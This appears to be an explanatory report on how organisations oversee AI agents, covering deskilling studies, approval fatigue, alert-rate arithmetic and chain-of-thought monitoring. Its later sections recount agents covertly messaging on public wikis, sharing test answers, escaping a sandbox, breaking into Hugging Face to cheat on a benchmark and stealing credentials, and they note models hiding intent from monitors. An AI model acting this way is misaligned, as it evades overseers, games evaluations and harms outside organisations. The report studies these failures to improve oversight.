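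Some employers also blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, a practice known as "AI-washing". If a firm dismisses staff because sales have fallen, blames AI, and rehires when sales recover, the layoffs will appear in surveys as a failed attempt at automation. By contrast, HRTechEdge reports that in Orgvue's 2026 survey, 23% of companies that had made layoffs had based them on general assumptions about AI rather than a specific analysis.

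Some large cuts have lasted. The software company Salesforce reduced its customer-support staff from 9,000 to 5,000 as AI agents came to handle half of all customer interactions, and SHRM reported in September 2025 that support costs had fallen by 17% since the start of that year. Those figures don't measure how quickly the remaining staff would catch a faulty agent. But only 20% of the 321 customer-service leaders surveyed by the research firm Gartner in October 2025 had reduced headcount while adopting AI, according to TechSpot.

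### Do the people who stay lose their skills?

A firm that keeps its experts may still lose fallback capacity if they get worse at working without the AI. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. From then on, examinations were randomly assigned by date to be done with or without the AI.

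Budzyń and colleagues looked only at examinations done without AI, comparing the three months before the tool was introduced with three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. It remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

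However, the study was observational, and the use of AI was not the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that doctors might have found less because they were tired or hurried. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further objections, including that nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking and that detection of advanced growths did not fall.

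In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was also below the 28.4% they had found without it in the first period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. But a heavier workload or a change in the patients could have lowered detection rates both with and without AI, so the comparison does not establish that doctors lost skill.

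A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

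| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the only significant change was that less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI. Some of these doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. The measure also leaves out small polyps, which the Polish study counted if they were adenomas.

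Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a difference in timing might reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any decline may therefore be temporary. An organisation that pauses its AI without warning puts its staff in the same position as the Polish doctors, because they expect the tool and suddenly have to work without it. If the decline is real but temporary, errors are most likely in the first hours or days of a pause.

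Neither study covers people who have stopped doing the work. The doctors in both countries still performed every colonoscopy, and the AI only pointed things out. A clerk whose agent handles refunds from start to finish gets no such practice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) describes the Polish finding as a signal that needs further testing. That caution applies even more to jobs that nobody has studied.

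Short experiments show that help from AI can give a false picture of what people can do alone. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants solved a series of problems with or without an AI assistant, then all worked unaided. Those who had been given the assistant solved fewer of the final problems (57%) and skipped more (20%) than those who had not. More people dropped out of the group without AI, which may have exaggerated the gap, so the researchers ran a second experiment to address this.

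*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar test with logic puzzles, in which participants could ask an AI for help during the middle phase. Those who asked for help scored 0.22 units of reward lower when they later worked unaided, while those who didn't ask scored 0.15 units higher. Participants chose whether to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Still, a manager who judges fallback capacity by how well staff perform with the AI is likely to overestimate it.

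### Staffing for a pause

A firm that keeps only enough staff for an AI system's day-to-day running may have too few when the system stops. IBM says that its AskHR assistant resolves 94% of routine human-resources queries and that the other 6% need a person. If the assistant stopped, a team just large enough to handle the 6% would receive nearly 17 times its usual number of queries. Many would be easy, but the team would still fall behind within hours.

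Recruitment is too slow to help during a pause, because whoever takes over has to be available when it begins. Tilo (2026) reports that only about half of the employers in the Careerminds survey who rehired after cutting jobs did so within six months. Former staff may also set conditions. In SHL's survey, nearly half of US workers said they would want a significant pay rise before returning to an employer that had laid them off, and 43% would want job security in writing.

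The retailer can estimate the value of keeping clerks who can handle refunds. They cut the cost of a pause from £1,000 an hour to £200, saving £800 an hour. If it costs £20,000 a year to keep two former clerks in other jobs, train them and release them when needed, the retailer breaks even at 25 hours of pauses a year.

That calculation leaves out pauses that the retailer would order only with the clerks available, such as one for a fraud warning with a 5% chance of being real. With the clerks, a pause costs £200 an hour, compared with an expected loss of £500 an hour from not pausing. Pausing to check such warnings therefore saves £300 an hour on average, even though most of them are false.

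Keeping staff is not enough if they no longer practise the work. The two clerks could process a share of refunds by hand each week, which would also give the firm a check on the agent's decisions. Asking staff whether they could manage without the agent is a weaker test. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026) reports an online survey in which only 15.3% of respondents said they would be significantly affected at work if AI and apps were unavailable, compared with 34.1% in their private lives. They may have been right, since many workplaces have other procedures to fall back on, but the survey recorded their expectations without testing them.

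Over several years, having staff who can take over from an AI system also depends on hiring beginners. IBM, which had cut thousands of jobs, plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the US in 2026. Its chief human-resources officer, Nickle LaMoreaux, argues that a company that stops hiring at that level will have "no pipeline" in three to five years. The retailer's two clerks learned the work by handling ordinary refunds, which the agent now does. When they leave, the firm will have nobody to replace them unless it has kept some refunds for new staff to learn on.

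## Noticing that something is wrong

In the retailer's Saturday incident, staff took 120 of the 190 minutes to notice the fault. The payment system had logged every refund from the first overpayment, but nobody looked at the log until the refund total set off an alarm. Staff can notice a fault only if a system records it, something turns the record into an alert, and the alert reaches a person who can understand it in the time available.

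### From a record to an alert

Software around an agent can log each command the agent runs, with the exact details and the effect. The AI model also produces text as it works, including reasoning before it acts and a summary when it finishes, but this text can be wrong about what happened. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who used an agent to order food. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

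The simplest alarms compare a number with a limit, as the retailer's does. Others check each action against a rule and can miss harm that builds up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, some steps later, asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the contents came from.

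Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from and ignores the agent's own account. If the record is incomplete, the monitor reports "unknown" instead of treating the action as safe. It caught 89.2% of 120 violations in a test. When the researchers let it block actions, the rate of harmful effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, though the blocking slightly hindered legitimate work.

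The non-profit Partnership on AI recommends this kind of live monitoring most strongly where the stakes are high, the actions are irreversible or the agent can choose freely among many tools. Its paper *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* also warns that a badly adjusted monitor may miss serious failures or overwhelm people with alerts.

An alert is useless if the people who receive it don't treat it as an alert, as happened with Knight's 97 emails. At OpenAI, automated classifiers pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can page staff. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the tools should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The company's default-to-pause rule then allows another 30 minutes, so a pause can come up to an hour after detection even if everyone meets the limits.

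The retailer's alarm showed the responder only that refunds were high, which also happens during a product recall. If it had listed the five largest refunds beside the customers' complaints, the responder would have seen that a customer who complained about one broken cup had been refunded for a whole dinner service.

### Why people miss failures

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem of supervising automatic equipment in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. When a machine takes over the routine work, the operator gets less practice and loses track of what the process is doing. But the operator must step in when the machine fails, which is when skill and awareness matter most. A more reliable machine fails less often, so its operator is even less prepared to step in.

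Operators of AI agents may also have to approve a stream of requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched off approval altogether, since leaving it on could mean hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, for example by showing a short command that started a script but not what the script would do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most prompts in commercial products show just one line of raw command.

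People soon stop reading approval prompts. In a study of 16 participants for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make them go away. This approval fatigue makes approvals a poor record of what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to get on with the work, rather than growing trust.

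Hossain and colleagues tested how much the display matters. They assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of an approval screen, 20 to each. Every volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent, six of them harmful.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
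| Details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Arranging the facts better may have helped further, but the 95% credible interval for the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points between the last two screens ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The researchers did not preregister the analysis and call it exploratory. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests. Half of the requests they saw were harmful, so they had much more reason to stay alert than an employee who sees one harmful request in a thousand.

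In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied faults that nothing drew attention to. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect that passed the checks in the other two. They told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

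Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. After 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who caught a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. They also spent more of that time not typing, perhaps reading or thinking. A manager who judges oversight by how confident staff are or how busy they look could easily pick the wrong people.

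A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty, with participants catching 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another. The difference remained after adjusting for difficulty.

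People at work can miss defects in code written by AI agents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites an agent from the coding company Lovable that wrote a faulty access check, which let in the people it should have blocked. Nobody noticed the fault, and it went out in more than 170 apps.

Automation bias can be worse when an agent's steps look sensible. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had participants check the work of a web-browsing agent in three studies of 12 people each. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified doing so by pointing to the agent's "reasonable" process. In the last study, a redesigned display helped participants find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the old display.

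Deliberate deception is even harder to notice. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that an attacker had manipulated. Only 8.6% noticed an attack, and technical experts were often more susceptible than others because they trusted the agent's process.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. Good oversight needs attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the work. People who use agents exercise these less, and they face more text than they can read, so they fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its stated plan. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at oversight over time.

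A decline in how carefully users check AI output could reinforce itself. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI models. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may favour agents that produce more of it, and users will then check even less.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. They respond to the suggestion that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts while the person tries to keep up. They accept that better displays would help, but point out that a tired or unpractised reader may not use an explanation well. They also don't expect better-aligned models to remove the need for oversight, partly because the training meant to align them relies on the same human approval.

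The experiments support the part of this argument about attention, since people did approve harmful requests, miss silent defects and relax after a success. But most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, so they cannot show whether months of overseeing agents make people worse at it. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who often used agents were no worse at resolving silent defects than people who rarely did. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen the results of their earlier work. That suggests feedback can help, though they may also have got used to the tasks. Trials of AI in colonoscopy, which come closer to measuring a lasting loss of skill, have had conflicting results.

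There is also evidence that overseeing an agent can help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight tasks alone on websites with manipulative designs and oversaw an agent doing eight more. According to Hossain and colleagues, oversight helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a comparison of oversight methods in which the method affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than how well they corrected them. Both results suggest that a firm may gain more by limiting what an agent can do than by asking its overseers to concentrate harder.

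The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility and do not measure it. They recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and assigning oversight to people who do not benefit when the agent's work is approved, and none of this advice depends on the loop. If these measures work, the decline is not inevitable and comes from how firms organise oversight.

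They also recommend planting known errors to see whether overseers catch them. The retailer could add 20 wrong refunds to the supervisors' queue over a few months and block the payments. If the supervisors caught 12, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. This estimate is imprecise but more informative than asking supervisors how carefully they check. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may be tempted to use the results in performance reviews.

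### How many alerts are real

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful runs are rare. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day, and 100 of them (0.1%) are harmful. A monitor flags 90% of the harmful runs and 1% of the harmless ones. The 90% is close to the detection rate that Hossain and colleagues measured, and the other figures are assumptions.

- Real alerts: 100 × 90% = 90
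- False alarms: 99,900 × 1% = 999
- Share of alerts that are real: 90 ÷ 1,089 = 8.3%

In general, if b is the share of runs that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

share of alerts that are real = bd ÷ (bd + (1 − b)f)

If only 0.01% of the runs were harmful, the same monitor would raise nine real alerts and 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. Airport scanners have the same problem. Hardly any passengers carry weapons, so nearly every bag that staff open is harmless.

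If each alert takes 15 minutes to review, 1,089 alerts take 272 hours. Someone who can review for six hours a day gets through 24 alerts, so the company needs 46 reviewers. With only ten, it can review 240 alerts a day, or 22% of them. If the reviewers pick alerts at random, they reach about 20 of the 90 real ones that day. The other 70 or so harmful runs have been flagged, but no one has looked at them yet.

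The company can make the monitor more or less strict by changing how much evidence triggers an alert. The detection and false-alarm rates in this table are again assumptions.

| Evidence needed | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Real alerts | False alarms | Share real | Reviewers | Harmful runs not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 97% | 5% | 97 | 4,995 | 1.9% | 213 | 3 |
| Moderate | 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% | 46 | 10 |
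| Strong | 70% | 0.1% | 70 | 100 | 41% | 8 | 30 |

The strictest setting fails to flag 30 runs, but some of them would trigger an alert later, as the evidence against them grew. A stricter threshold therefore saves reviewers' time but delays some alerts.

The retailer faces the same trade-off. Suppose its alarm sounds when refunds are £1,200 above the day's forecast. At £600 an hour, the overpayments took two hours to reach that limit. With a £600 limit, the alarm would have sounded an hour earlier, at 10 a.m. But if busy days push refunds £600 above the forecast 40 times a year, and £1,200 above it only three times, the lower limit would cause 37 more false alarms a year. At 25 minutes each, they would take about 15 hours of the responder's time, and the responder might start to ignore the alarm.

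The choice of limit matters much less for a fraud that takes £10,000 an hour, because losses would pass £1,200 in about seven minutes and £600 in under four. An alarm based on a total is slowest to catch small, steady losses, so the retailer could leave the limit where it is and add a separate check for refunds larger than the price of the damaged item.

A second automated check can also reduce the reviewers' work. If it keeps 90% of the real alerts from the moderate setting and removes 90% of the false ones, 81 real alerts and 100 false ones remain, and eight reviewers are enough. The second check discards nine real alerts in this example, and it helps less if it tends to flag the same harmless runs as the first. OpenAI's automated investigator plays a similar role.

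Reviewers make mistakes too. Hossain's volunteers approved 24% of harmful requests when using the best screen. If reviewers wrongly cleared real alerts at the same rate, they would recognise 68 of the 90. This is only a rough guide because the two tasks differ, but it shows why a monitor's detection rate overstates what the organisation as a whole will notice.

### Monitoring a model's written reasoning

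Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, in what researchers call a chain of thought. A second AI model can read this reasoning along with the record of actions. The record shows what the first model did, and the reasoning may also show what it is trying to do, sometimes before it does any harm. For example, a model might delete a file as routine tidying or to hide a mistake, and its reasoning may indicate which.

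In August 2026 OpenAI extended this kind of monitoring from its "highest risk workloads" to all training and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools, and to all use of its then-unreleased model Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes the company's estimate that the monitoring requires extra computing equal to "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored". Inference is the computation a model uses when it runs. Monitoring $1 million of inference would therefore cost about $200,000.

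The increase in the company's total bill depends on how much of its work it monitors, which it has not disclosed. If it monitored a quarter of its work, the total would rise by 5%. Partnership on AI had warned that monitoring could cost about as much as running the agents, so adding 20% to the cost of the monitored work is fairly cheap. The estimate covers computing but not the salaries of the people who answer the alerts.

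The main objection is that the written reasoning may not reflect what drives the model. Forlini cites research, including work by Anthropic's scientists, which found that a chain of thought does not always accurately describe a model's motives. The Next Web quotes an earlier OpenAI finding that the technique "can cause a model to hide its intent". A model penalised in training for suspicious reasoning may learn to leave the reasoning out and still take the action. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

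Suspicious reasoning is therefore worth investigating, but innocent-looking reasoning is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Organisations still need to check the system's actions, which also catches faults that involve no bad intent. A monitor that read only the reasoning of the retailer's agent would have found nothing wrong, because the agent would have reasoned correctly that the database gave the price of the cup as £180 and that it should refund that amount.

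### The wiki incident

Sometimes people outside the organisation are the first to notice. In 2026 OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers, as a message board, and some of their messages contained test answers. The posts began in mid-May, and Business Today (2026) reports that the site's moderator noticed them on 2 June and took them for spam. When the moderator began to delete pages, the agents created backups. The moderator could see that something was wrong but had no way to pause the agents.

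Outside researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale and the AI researcher Cormac Slade Byrd, found the posts in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents. Seetharaman and Satter reported in Reuters that the researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by agents (*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*). The agents had given themselves 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*.

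The researchers recognised the posts as the work of AI agents from their speed and their focus on the sort of technical questions that AI companies use in tests. About half of the names suggested a link to OpenAI, and server logs showed that much of the activity came from a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. The researchers published their report on 4 September. The next day, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour*, 2026).

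OpenAI knew of the incident before the report came out, and Seetharaman and Satter's sources said that officials had learned of it weeks earlier. In a statement quoted in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the incident similar to others it had already disclosed. OpenAI has not made clear when its staff first noticed the posts, so the public record shows only that the moderator saw them within about three weeks after they began.

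It is also unclear why OpenAI's own monitoring did not stop the posts sooner. Before August the company closely monitored only its riskiest work, so problems in other runs could go unnoticed. A break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, also went undetected for more than a week in July, according to Seetharaman and Satter.

Outsiders kept finding more websites that OpenAI's agents had used for unauthorised communication. On 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that researchers had identified more than ten further sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who were still discovering new ones. The outsiders had only public traces to work from, but they were looking in places that the company's alerts may not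 have covered.

An organisation can use what outsiders see if it gives them a way to report it and has someone on duty to read the reports. A moderator who takes agents' posts for spam may not know which company to contact, so an agent that writes to other people's websites should identify its operator. The retailer has an easier task because its customers know who they are dealing with. A customer who asks for a refund on a cup and receives £180 knows about the mistake long before the refund total reaches any limit. Few may offer to return the money, but a message asking each customer to confirm the item and the amount would give the honest ones a simple way to report the error.

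## Seeing a warning and letting the system run

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble three times before the break-in, the first time more than six weeks earlier. Each time, the testing continued or soon resumed.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can attack weaknesses in software. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they exchanged messages through one of OpenAI's internal servers, got onto the internet and broke into other organisations' systems, mainly to learn how to cheat on the test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents that used this improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Most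 of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report that gives dates for what its staff noticed and did. The last two columns of the table show the number of days from each warning to 11 July, when the break-in started, and to 19 July, when responders began to stop the tests.

| Date | What staff learned | What they did | Days to break-in | Days to first stop |
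|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was using the message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | The work continued | 46 | 54 |
| 27 June | An alert led to agents misusing the internal server during a test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | 14 | 22 |
| 5 July | Someone or something had taken control of the server | Staff repaired it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July | 6 | 14 |
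| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by AI agents | OpenAI asked on 17 July whether its own data was affected | – | 3 |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of the server's access rights | Responders began stopping the tests 5½ hours later | – | 0 |

### The warnings in May and June

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company knew by then that its models were using a software vulnerability to get online. OpenAI describes the vulnerability and the team's observation together, but does not confirm that the team knew how the agents had got online.

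OpenAI has not said how the team interpreted the behaviour or whom the team told. The team may have seen it as reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. Researchers often see reward hacking, and OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has observed. An agent that asks other agents for a missing file can look like a nuisance that spoils an experiment but endangers no one outside it.

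Stopping a training run can waste a lot of expensive computing, so the team may have been right not to stop one on this evidence alone. But telling the security staff would have taken a few minutes. If they had known in May that agents were communicating and getting online, they could have recognised the later alerts as part of a pattern.

The second warning came on Saturday 27 June, when a cybersecurity tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using the server both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the test.

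OpenAI does not give their reasons. People expect a test of hacking skill to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the alert may have seemed normal once someone had traced it to the test. But ExploitGym gave each agent its own target, and OpenAI's network was not one of them, so the activity could still be harmful even though it came from the test.

If OpenAI had stopped the test, it would probably have lost only some computing time and a few days, because staff can run a test again. Under the pause rule described earlier, even a modest chance of serious harm would have justified that loss.

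The delay may have seemed a bigger problem inside the company. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier because they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the two employees, the company added no security measures. Nobody has shown that the on-call staff knew of this exchange, but employees who expect managers to resent a delay have a reason not to propose one.

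### Repairing the server and restarting the tests

Late on 4 July, the agents used the server so heavily that it crashed. An alert followed the next day, the Sunday of a US holiday weekend. This time responders found an unauthorised user account and other changes that only an administrator could have made. They took the server offline, kept its contents for investigation and cancelled the agents' credentials.

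A rebuilt server was running early on 6 July. That day, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the weakness. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route.

The response to the security fault was quick. Responders found the weakness, closed it, told the software's maker and restored the service within about two days. But OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. On-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, and OpenAI does not explain why the leaders had not heard about it.

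Keeping all research offline would have held up many other projects, which used the server to install software. But OpenAI could have restored the server for them and left the hacking tests off until someone had worked out why the agents had attacked it. Pausing the tests would have delayed OpenAI's measurements of what its models could do, which it uses to choose safeguards before a release.

### How Hugging Face stopped the attack

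The agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face's forensic timeline puts the last recovered action about 58 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday 13 July (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). The break-in ended after Hugging Face's security team cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Many of the agents' runs had already ended on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish.

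Hugging Face's staff also failed to act on warnings. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* explains that Hugging Face's software detected the attack but did not get the staff's attention. The software had also blocked many attempted attacks over several days without anyone responding. According to noze, nobody had raised the severity of the alerts as they should have.

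SANS's *SEC536*, the description of a security course, says Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure after the attack because staff could not tell leftover test code from real malicious software. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which announced the attack on 16 July, says the company had changed its alerts so that a serious one would page a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The company had also reported the attack to law enforcement, but did not yet know whose AI was responsible.

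### From OpenAI's enquiry to containment

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face had described an autonomous system that seemed to be built on software for security research. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had taken control of a server during a security test, though the staff who made the enquiry may not have known about that incident. Checking OpenAI's logs for a connection would have taken some staff time but would not have required stopping anything.

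The break-in at Hugging Face was over by then, but agents were still attacking OpenAI's own network. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a cybersecurity tool raised an alert about the server. It was 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert.

Much of the damage inside OpenAI happened during those hours. From 14:43 the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* points out. They also created an administrator account, which responders deleted at 00:55 the next day. OpenAI does not say how much of the delay was spent judging the alert, deciding what to do and stopping the agents. But its staff connected the alert to ExploitGym only later, so they must have spent part of the time working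 out what to stop.

On 20 July, OpenAI realised that it and Hugging Face were investigating the same incident, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave in August. It realised this when responders asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials they had found among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack.

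OpenAI contained the agents in stages. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running, cut off outgoing network access for the research systems involved and removed the agents' access to the server. Responders also deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the family of research models was shut down, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible and models derived from it. But on 29 July staff found and shut down another version from the same family, which they had missed.

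### Why staff treated the signs as ordinary faults

Technical staff have routines for common problems. When a service crashes, they restore it. When someone breaks in, they close the weakness, cancel the stolen credentials and warn the software's maker. OpenAI's responders did all of this in early July. Neither routine requires anyone to ask why an AI system behaved as it did or whether it would do it again.

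At the retailer, fixing the order database would have been enough, because the refund agent only overpaid when it was given wrong prices. But closing one weakness still left OpenAI's agents with a reason to look for another way out, because they had the same unsolved tasks and still tended to look for ways around them. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

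The model had also changed since before the trouble began. The research agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July had been in training while the first board and the unauthorised internet access were available. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for such behaviour. Rebuilding the server returned it to a safer state but did not change what the model had learned.

Information about the agents was also scattered. One team had seen the message board in May, on-call staff had traced it in June, and responders had found the damaged server in July. Anyone who knew about all three would have seen agents misusing the same server, with more serious consequences each time. OpenAI has not identified anyone who did before the break-in. Four sources told Reuters that OpenAI runs many fast tests at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data, according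 to The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

Better evidence of what the agents were trying to do might have helped. OpenAI monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those monitors did not run on the tests involved in the incident. Responders therefore saw changes to a server, which could have looked much the same if a human hacker had made them.

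OpenAI had left some safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities. That is a good reason to remove filters that would stop a model from attempting a task, but a much weaker reason to go without monitoring, because a monitor that only reads the model's reasoning would not lower its score.

OpenAI now accepts that misbehaviour by agents may not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that responding to it can take several specialist teams. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, already had sections on detecting, sorting and investigating critical safety incidents, but such a plan is only useful if the first people who see a problem recognise that it applies.

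Outside accounts emphasise different parts of the failure. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) focuses on the response, while CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment (making a model pursue the aims its developers intended) as of security. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone would prevent a repeat. The events of early July support their view, since the agents were online again within about a day of the restart even though OpenAI had improved the server's security.

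### What OpenAI and its critics say about the delay

OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the blog post it published the same day, it writes that they "should have". With the second wording, OpenAI admits that it made a mistake, not only that a faster response was possible.

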